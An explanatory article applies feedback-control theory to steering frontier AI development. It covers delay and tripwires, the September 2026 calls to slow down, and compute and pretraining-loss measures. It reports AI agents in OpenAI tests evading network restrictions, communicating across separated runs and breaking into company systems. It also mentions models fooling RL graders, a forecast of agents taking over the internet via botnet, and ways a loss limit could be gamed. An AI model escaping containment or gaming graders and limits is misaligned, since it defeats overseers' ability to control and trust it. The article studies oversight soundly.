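# Feedback and monitoring mechanisms for correcting the course of advanced AI development

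## Steering AI development by feedback

Feedback control keeps a process within bounds by measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target or limit, and acting on the difference. Engineers use it in boilers, aircraft and power grids. The companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, now apply it to AI development. They test what a new model can do, compare the results with limits they wrote down beforehand, and add safeguards, delay or stop when the model reaches a limit. Some regulators require parts of this procedure. Testing a model can take weeks and deciding how to respond takes longer, so the next model may be in training before anyone has acted on the last one's results.

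### The loop and its parts

A room thermostat has all the parts of such a loop. A thermometer reads the air temperature, and a switch compares the reading with the number on the dial. If the room is too cold, the switch turns on the boiler, then turns it off when the thermometer shows that the room has warmed. Engineers call the thermometer the sensor, the switch the controller and the boiler the actuator, the part that changes the process. The loop is "closed" because the boiler's effect on the room returns to the switch through the thermometer. A timer that ran the boiler from six to eight every morning would not close the loop, because it would run the boiler even if the room were already warm.

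In AI development, the process being controlled is the growth of capability from one model to the next. The sensors are tests, such as sets of questions with known answers or trial hacking tasks, and a company's internal data, such as how much faster its researchers work with a model's help. The controllers are chief executives, boards and, where the law gives them power, regulators. Their actuators are delaying a training run or release, restricting who may use a model and for what, and withdrawing a model already in use.

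Steering by feedback is what engineers call "control". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that came out of a conference of AI scientists from eleven countries, uses the word in the same way, to mean monitoring a system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. It applies the term only after a system exists. But it also recommends that developers assess risks against thresholds that require specific action, and base development decisions on the results, so in effect the loop starts earlier.

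The comparison with a thermostat is inexact in three ways. Capability is harder to measure than temperature because it has no agreed scale, and Song and colleagues warn that standard tests miss much of the complexity of the real world. A room cools once the boiler is off, but a company that stops training still has the models it has already built, and its competitors carry on. Unlike a thermostat, the executives who decide on a delay also have a stake in the outcome, because their companies lose money by it.

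Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook, which Caltech hosts online, defines feedback broadly, as two or more changing systems connected so that each influences the other. This covers loops that amplify a change as well as loops that damp it. AI development now contains an amplifying loop, because better models help to build the next models. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from hardly being able to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. The corrective loop therefore has to restrain a process that is gaining speed.

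### Where the course can change

A company can intervene at five stages of a model's life. The first is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The network stores what it learns in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A pretraining run occupies a large data centre for weeks or months. The company can postpone the run, shrink it or leave material out of the training text before it starts. Halting the run midway leaves very expensive chips idle.

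The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of a model's skill as an agent, working through long tasks with little supervision, comes from this stage. It can also teach the model bad habits, because fooling the grader can score as well as doing the task. Developers can change the tasks or the grader, or return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

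The company's staff then start using the model for programming and research, often well before any customer sees it. The company can limit which computers the model can reach and require a person's approval for certain actions. At release, it chooses who gets access and with what safeguards. Once the public is using the model, the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters or take the model down, as long as the model runs on the company's servers. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

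*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of who holds authority over frontier AI, describes the decision to release a model as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. People tend to see the release decision as the moment of control, but earlier choices about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor may have already made the release inevitable.

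### Feedback and feedforward

Feedback acts on measurements, while feedforward acts on a forecast. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001), explain the difference by adding a second thermometer outside a house, so that when the weather turns cold, the heating can start before the room has lost any warmth. But forecasts leave things out. If someone switches on the oven at the same moment, the room overheats. Such errors accumulate unless something measures the room itself and corrects them.

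Feedback's weakness is that it can respond only after an error occurs. It works well for heating houses because rooms cool gradually and a sensitive thermostat can react to a change of a tenth of a degree. When a disturbance arrives suddenly or grows faster than the response, Heylighen and Joslyn think only feedforward, which acts before the error occurs, will work. For example, a person who sees a gun pointed at them should move before feeling the bullet. They also describe buffering, a passive protection that needs no measurement, such as the insulation in a wall. Work to make society more resilient to AI, which Song and colleagues include among their priorities, plays a somewhat similar role.

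Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. The driver can try to see farther or slow down, and most proposals for steering AI amount to one or both of these.

An AI company uses feedback when it waits for the test results of a finished model. It uses feedforward when it estimates from earlier models what the next one will be able to do, and tightens its security before training starts. Feedforward is hard to avoid when measurements arrive late. If a test result takes two months, the company may have improved the model in the meantime, so its leaders need a forecast even to know what the model can do today. The faster the process grows, the less delay a feedback loop can tolerate. Forecasts of AI progress are often wrong, so Song and colleagues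 want forecasters to keep revising them against field tests and data on actual use.

### Ashby's regulator and Collingridge's dilemma

Much of this theory goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) showed that a regulator that acts only on errors can never be perfect. Ashby's example is a heated water bath in a laboratory. Its thermostat cannot respond to a person walking up with a cold flask; it responds only when the water has begun to cool. The thermostat detects disturbances only through changes in the temperature it is meant to hold steady, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no information about disturbances to act on.

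In Ashby's account, partial success is still very valuable when harm comes in degrees. An animal becomes dehydrated gradually before it dies of thirst, so a small early error prompts the response that prevents a large one. Whether AI failures will also be gradual is disputed. If the first serious failure could be catastrophic, developers cannot rely on learning from harm and need to measure something that precedes it, as tests for dangerous capabilities try to do. Ashby also gives an example of this kind of regulation, in which a mouse runs for its hole when a cat approaches, before the cat has hurt it.

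His best-known result is the law of requisite variety. Picture a table with a row for each possible disturbance and a column for each response open to the regulator. The disturbance fixes the row, the regulator picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in any column, so that no single response has the same effect on two different disturbances. Then with nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator can at best narrow the outcomes to 9/3, or three. With one response it can narrow nothing. If V stands for variety on a logarithmic scale, D for disturbances, R for responses and E for outcomes, the law reads

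V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where K, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, is the variety that buffering absorbs.

The condition about columns matters when applying this to AI. Withholding a model from the public deals with many kinds of misuse at once, so a developer does not need a separate response to each. But withholding does not prevent theft of the weights or stop a model from causing damage inside the company. A safety policy that controls only the release decision therefore has too few responses. Coarse sensing also limits control, and Ashby gives the example of a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen alongside that of a ship with a stuck rudder.

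The subject's other root is the study of technology policy. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and still being able to change the technology, and that people usually have only one of these. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone knows the effects, but many other technologies depend on the car as it is.

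Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, divides Collingridge's dilemma into a "prediction horn" and a "control horn", which correspond closely to the failures of feedforward and of feedback. Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive, and that nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for without forecasting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. He also doubts that the dilemma is so strict, since what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of any car in 1908.

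Croy's objection seems at least partly right for AI. Frontier models come in series, so a developer can learn about the model in training from the one already in use. But dependence is also growing quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that extend years ahead.

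### Three conditions

Collingridge's two requirements leave out the people who have to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues put them back. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Taken together, these accounts suggest that a feedback loop can correct the course of AI development only under three conditions:

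- the signal arrives in time;
- someone has the authority to act on it;
- the action still changes the outcome.

The car of 1908 failed the first condition, and today's car comes close to failing the third. The second is easy to overlook because a company can have excellent tests and a working off switch but nobody responsible for using them. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that the necessary powers are divided. AI companies build and decide, outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, which is perhaps harsh on a new institution but a sensible default.

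### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Mostly specialists had discussed these questions until Saturday 12 September 2026, when the heads of leading AI laboratories said publicly that development should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival laboratory, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the laboratories were racing towards self-improving systems.

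Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a report by a United Nations scientific panel, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026, communicated across runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

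Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident could be seen as the kind of small error from which Ashby's regulator learns. But Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Much of his case rests on this forecast. The UN panel did not take the containment of this incident as assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

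Others had called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, whereas an extra year or two now would give them something to study. By "pacing" he means that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it; training would continue. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have nearly the same access as employees, then moving to common limits among democratic countries, and then to global agreements. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take the first step and said it need not wait for legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

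David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued the same day that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to begin without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei had partly conceded the point about adversaries in his essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. The same problem exists between companies, since each can slow only its own work. A laboratory could therefore fully meet the first two conditions, a timely warning and a chief executive willing to act on it, without much changing the pace of the field.

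In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had by then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

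## How delay limits the control of a growing process

The faster a process grows, the sooner a signal must arrive to be useful.

Suppose that capability is a single number that doubles every *d* months. The total lag, *L*, is the time from the moment capability reaches a limit to the moment the response takes effect. Growth continues in the meantime, so capability ends up at

limit × 2^(L/d)

Capability reaches 2^(L/d) times the limit before the correction takes effect, where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. A lag of one doubling time lets capability reach twice the limit, and a lag of two lets it reach four times the limit.

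A company that wants to stay below some danger level therefore has to respond early. It needs a tripwire, a measurable threshold with a response fixed in advance, and the tripwire belongs at

danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer.

### Adding up the lag

In the worst case, a model crosses the tripwire just after a round of tests has begun, and those tests miss it. The company then waits a full testing interval for the next round, waits while the tests run, takes time to decide, and waits for its decision to have an effect. The total lag is the sum of these four periods. The first two make up the measurement lag, the time before anyone has a usable result.

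Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models double in capability every four months. The company tests them every three months, takes one month to run the tests, and takes another month to decide and act. The total delay, *L*, is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 months. The overshoot is 2^(5/4), or about 2.4 times, so the company has to set its tripwire at 42% of the danger level.

If the model crosses the tripwire just before a round of tests, the lag is only two months and the overshoot is 1.4 times. The average lag is three and a half months, but the company has to plan for five because it does not know in advance when the model will cross.

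Shortening any part of the lag lets the company raise the tripwire. If it cut the month of deciding and acting to a week, it could set the tripwire at 48% of the danger level. Testing every six weeks instead would allow 55%, and testing without gaps would allow 71%. In this example the wait between tests is the largest part of the lag, so more frequent testing helps most.

### When growth speeds up unnoticed

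If the doubling time falls from four months to two and nobody notices, the tripwire stays at 42% of the danger level and the lag stays at five months, but the overshoot rises to 2^(5/2), or 5.7 times. Capability then reaches 0.42 × 5.7, or 2.4 times the danger level. This equals the original overshoot because halving the doubling time squares the overshoot, and the buffer cancels only one of the two factors of 2.4.

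At the new pace, capability climbs from the tripwire to the danger level in two and a half months. In the worst case, it reaches the danger level two weeks before the next round of tests. To be safe, the company would have needed a tripwire at 18% of the danger level. It could instead have kept the old tripwire and halved the lag to two and a half months, but running the tests and acting on them take two months, so it would have had to start a new round every two weeks.

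The company might notice the change in its own results. Between one round and the next, capability should grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the old pace and 2.8 at the new one. Even fairly rough tests would probably detect that difference, but the company needs two rounds at the new pace to see it, and the second may come too late.

Capability can also overshoot the danger level when growth speeds up gradually. If the doubling time falls steadily from four months to two over the five-month lag, capability grows by a factor of 3.3 in that period and peaks at 1.4 times the danger level. The amplifying loop in AI development could produce such an acceleration, and the one Amodei reported in September 2026 may be an example.

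### Steady correction

A tripwire acts once. A company might prefer to correct its course all the time, easing off when its models run ahead of plan and speeding up when they fall behind. The standard simple model of this is the equation

dx/dt = r x(t) − k x(t − L)

Here *x* is the gap between actual and planned capability, and *r* is the growth rate, ln 2 ÷ *d*, or about 0.69/*d*. The term *r x(t)* makes any gap widen by itself, as a company's lead grows when it uses its better models to build the next ones. The correction term, *k x(t − L)*, is proportional to the gap *L* months ago, and the gain, *k*, sets its strength. The loop is stable if every gap eventually closes.

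The gain has to be larger than *r*, because otherwise the growth outruns the correction. If the gain is too large, though, a correction based on an old reading keeps pushing after the gap has closed, so capability swings to the other side, and each swing is wider than the last. A longer lag lowers this upper limit on the gain. When *rL* reaches 1, the upper limit has fallen to *r*, and no gain works.

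Substituting x = e^(st) into the equation gives s = r − k e^(−sL), and the loop is stable only if every solution *s* has a negative real part. When *k* equals *r*, one solution is s = 0. Raising *k* by a small amount Δk moves that solution by −Δk/(1 − rL), so it becomes negative (decay) if *rL* is below 1 and positive (growth) if *rL* is above 1. In the second case, no further increase in *k* gives it a negative real part. *A simple derivation of all stabilizing proportional controllers* (Nesimioglu and Soylemez) treats the general problem for first-order systems with a delay.

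Since *r* is ln 2 ÷ *d*, the condition *rL* < 1 means that the lag must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. With a five-month lag and a doubling time of four months, the example company has *rL* = 0.87 and can barely keep control. Its gain has to be between 1 and 1.23 times the growth rate, so it would need to know that rate rather precisely. If the doubling time is two months, *rL* is 1.73 and no gain works. With the same lag, the doubling time must be longer than about three and a half months for control to be possible.

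Using the worst-case lag throughout slightly understates the company's control, because its information is sometimes more recent. The average lag of three and a half months gives 0.61 and 1.21, which doesn't change the conclusion in either case. The equation also overstates the company's control in one respect, because it lets a correction lower *x* as easily as raise it. A company can slow its progress but can hardly erase what its researchers have learned to build.

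### A limit on every controller

A more elaborate controller that also reacts to how quickly the gap is changing can in theory cope with *rL* up to 2, so the faster case may still be controllable. But delay limits how well any controller can perform.

Engineers measure this limitation with the complementary sensitivity, *T*, the factor by which the loop passes measurement errors on to the process it controls. *T* depends on the frequency of the errors, since a loop may filter out rapid fluctuations but pass on a slow drift. Åström (2020) states in *Feedback Fundamentals* that for a process with growth rate *r* and delay *L*, the peak of *T* across all frequencies is at least e^(rL).

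Because *r* = ln 2 ÷ d, e^(rL) equals 2^(L/d). The overshoot of the tripwire and the smallest possible peak of *T* are therefore equal, at 2.4 in the slower case and 5.7 in the faster one. Both arise because an error grows before the response to it arrives.

The ingredients of the proof are in Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from Lund University. Engineers treat *T* as a function of a complex number *s*. Imaginary values of *s* represent steady oscillations, and positive real values represent exponential growth. The process's response is unbounded at s = r, so T(r) = 1 for any controller. The delay puts a factor of e^(−sL) into *T* that no controller can remove, so the rest of *T* must equal e^(rL) at s = r. By the maximum modulus principle, the rest of *T* must be at least this large for some steady oscillation. The delay factor has size 1 for any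 steady oscillation, so the size of *T* itself must be at least e^(rL) for that one.

A high peak also makes the loop fragile. In Åström's account, a loop is sure to remain stable only if the relative error in the engineers' model of the process stays below 1/T. At the worst rhythm, the example company's model of AI progress must be off by less than 42% in the slower case and 18% in the faster one to guarantee stability.

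Engineers therefore keep *rL* well below 1. Åström recommends a limit of 0.33 and illustrates it with a person balancing a stick on a fingertip, which is harder with a short stick because it falls faster. With a lag of 0.07 seconds in the nervous system, a person can reliably balance a stick longer than about half a metre, while a camera-guided machine with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one as short as four centimetres. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of online course notes on single-input, single-output systems, gives a somewhat looser rule. A loop has to respond at a rate above 2*r* to control the growth, and the delay keeps that rate below about 1/*L*, so *rL* has to be under one half. The example company fails both rules even when its models double only every four months.

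| With a total lag of 5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| *rL* | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Gains that stabilise the loop | 1 to 1.23 times *r* | none |
| Longest lag that proportional correction can bear | 5.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Longest lag under Åström's rule | 1.9 months | about 1 month |
| Smallest possible peak of *T* | 2.4 | 5.7 |

### Stein's warning

In *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, Gunter Stein (1989) told control engineers that they had come to value abstract mathematics above its physical consequences. The printed version, Stein (2003), treats unstable processes, whose deviations grow if left alone, as practically synonymous with dangerous ones. It also discusses a conservation law that goes back to Hendrik Bode. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them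 at others, and Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it. For an unstable process, the amplification outweighs the suppression.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, ran into this limit. Once disturbed, its nose drifted away at a rate of 6 per second, so the error doubled about every eighth of a second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Several teams designed controllers for it with software that hid the limit, and they agreed that the limit was real only late in the project, after heated arguments. Military rules required a phase margin, a reserve against extra delay, of 45 degrees, but the hardware allowed at most about 35. The aircraft flew with a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident, so a loop can work with thin margins if its designers know how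 thin they are. Stein's rule of thumb is that the hardware should be able to respond at ten times the rate of growth. Applied loosely to AI models that double every four months, this would allow a lag of two or three weeks.

Stein's other main example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986, where the growth was fairly slow by the standards of control engineering. In the last seconds the reactor's power was growing at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, which is as easy to control as balancing a ten-foot stick. The problem was the actuators. Operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods, leaving six to eight in the reactor when regulations required at least 30. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller drove in its available rods at full speed, but their effect was too small and too slow. Operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could have saved the plant.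 Running the reactor at such low power was forbidden only by a written rule, and Stein blames the designers for not building that rule into the hardware.

A correction of limited strength can stabilise a growing process only near its target. If *u* is the strongest possible correction in the equation above, growth exceeds even the full correction once the gap is larger than u/r, and the gap keeps widening. Doubling the growth rate halves the largest gap from which recovery is possible. For the example company, it also raises the overshoot from 2.4 times to 5.7 times.

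### Where the model fails

Engineers built this theory for simpler things than the pace of AI development, so applying its results here is an illustration. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that help run vehicles and other machines, where an agent's thinking time adds to the delay. The quantities in those systems are physical and the delays can be measured. The growth of AI capability differs in several ways.

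A doubling time applies only to a particular measurement, because different AI capabilities can grow at different rates. Skill at hacking might double every three months while skill at chemistry doubles every twelve, and with the same lag, the two would need very different buffers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly expect assessments to treat each kind of failure separately, because an overall score can hide weak protection in one area behind improvements elsewhere. Even for a single capability, a doubled score does not necessarily mean doubled harm.

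Capability may also grow in jumps, rising in one step when a company trains a new model. Suppose each model is three times as capable as the one before. A model at 40% of the danger level would not set off a tripwire at 42%, but its successor would be at 120%. Testing finished models more often would not help, because there is nothing in between to test. The buffer has to cover the largest plausible jump as well as the lag, which here puts the tripwire at a third of the danger level or lower. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems already in use can also change abruptly, for instance when someone connects them to new tools. One advantage of jumps is that capability does not grow between them, so a company could let its measurements catch up by finishing its tests of each model before starting work on the next.

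The stability condition does not apply to a full stop, because a stop removes the growth instead of balancing it as steady correction must. There is no gain to set wrongly and no oscillation, so a company in the faster case, with *rL* at 1.73, can still stop. It will still overshoot, because the decision to stop takes just as long to reach and carry out, and capability climbs to 5.7 times the tripwire before growth ends.

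Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for cases in which consequential changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them. They argue that this lag need not be fatal, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and developers can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready. Their argument seems right only for dangers that begin with release.

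### How people handle delay

The equations describe a controller that always applies its rule. People do this less reliably, at least in the laboratory. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used the game as an experiment.

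Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a beer factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below them in the chain and place orders with the player above. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive. Each case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Players may not talk about strategy, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Customers ask for four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

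Sterman collected 48 games over four years and discarded those with errors in the players' bookkeeping. The 44 players in the remaining eleven games included students and senior executives and, if anything, did slightly better than the rest. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that a computer had tuned using the same limited information. A single increase of four cases in customer demand set off waves of shortage and glut that lasted about 21 weeks each. The swings grew along the chain toward the factory, where orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week.

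Most of the trouble came from players overlooking beer they had already ordered. They ordered more when their stock ran low, saw no improvement the next week because the beer had not yet arrived, and ordered again. Sterman estimated that they took account of only 34% of the beer they had on order. One factory manager ignored it entirely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this manager raised production orders from 4 to 50 and ended up with 69 unwanted cases in stock. On another team, a factory manager who counted everything on order stopped increasing orders before the shortage peaked, and this manager's orders swung less than the distributor's.

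AI companies also have a pipeline, made up of untested models still in training and safeguards that staff have begun to build but not yet switched on. An executive who looks only at finished test results will miss both, and may respond too late to growing capability and then overreact because the first safeguards seem to have done nothing. Accounting for the pipeline means projecting the last result forward. In the slower example, models are twice as capable as a four-month-old result shows.

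The game's time pressure and poor information might explain some of the failure, but Sterman had found similar mistakes without them. In an earlier experiment, each participant made the investment decisions for a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. Their decisions still produced large cycles when the inputs did not cycle, and they underestimated the delay between a decision and its effect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a version of the beer game in which every player knew how probable each level of customer demand was, and the swings still grew along the chain.

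After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and few guessed that demand had been almost constant. They blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused, and many thought better forecasts would have prevented them. Sterman concludes that better forecasts would have helped a little, but even a perfect forecast does not stop a manager who ignores the pipeline of undelivered orders from ordering too much.

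## What can be measured: compute, training loss, capability and research speed

The calculations above treated capability as one number with a known doubling time, but nobody has such a number. Companies and regulators use four substitutes: how much computation goes into training a model, how well the model predicts text, how it scores on tests, and how fast researchers build the next model with AI's help.

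### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers carry out while training a model. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip completes per second and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^26 operations after 58 days. The company plans all three quantities before the run begins, so training compute is available earlier than any other measure.

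Compute appealed to lawmakers because they wanted to single out the most powerful models before anyone had built or tested them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, uses the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover and were never meant to show that a model is dangerous.

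Compute is a good proxy for capability as long as training methods stay similar. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

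In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most". Even so, some of the world's best models needed less than a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

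Better training methods explain much of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and a model with that capability will no longer meet the legal threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had always regarded a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point and had recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, which seems a more lasting solution.

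A company can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold. It can train a small model on a large one's answers, or run the finished model for longer on each question, which uses compute after training. Total spending is harder to disguise. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. This total indicates what the company could build, but it reveals little about any particular model.

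### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the model itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so the loss is 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a long text that the model has not seen.

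A company can track a model's loss during training. Kaplan adds that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore interrupt a training run, whereas most capability tests need a finished model.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that all developers could share. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, skill at prediction should track general ability better than a list of particular skills, and it would remain a valid measure if AI took over the research.

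*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the essay's figures, which are OpenAI's own. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

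Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His essay, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), gives an example of such a milestone: a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Pachocki did not name a first limit. Without one, the proposal is still some way from being a tripwire.

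There may be little time to agree on one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The figures give the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own software code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

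The second trend is based on less than a year of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits the sample of test text is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One of Ord's objections is that recent models train on more code, so testing on code makes them look better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous writing for models with published weights, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results. That makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

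### Comparing laboratories

A common limit on loss would require a standard scale, which does not yet exist. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each company divides text differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of 25%. One model treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. The product is still 25%, but the average loss per token is 0.69.

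Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of loss per token would place Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They seem to be right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

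The choice of test text is harder to settle. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that when Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki, only the shapes of the two companies' curves could be compared, because each company had used its own code and units. A shared text would solve this only if it stayed out of every company's training data, because a model's loss is misleadingly low on text it was trained on. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

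Companies could also game the measure. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high, and a model can predict text badly in ways that hardly affect its capability. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it can be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. A company could easily sabotage the predictions, but an inspector who could retest the model on a different text would catch the clumsier attempts.

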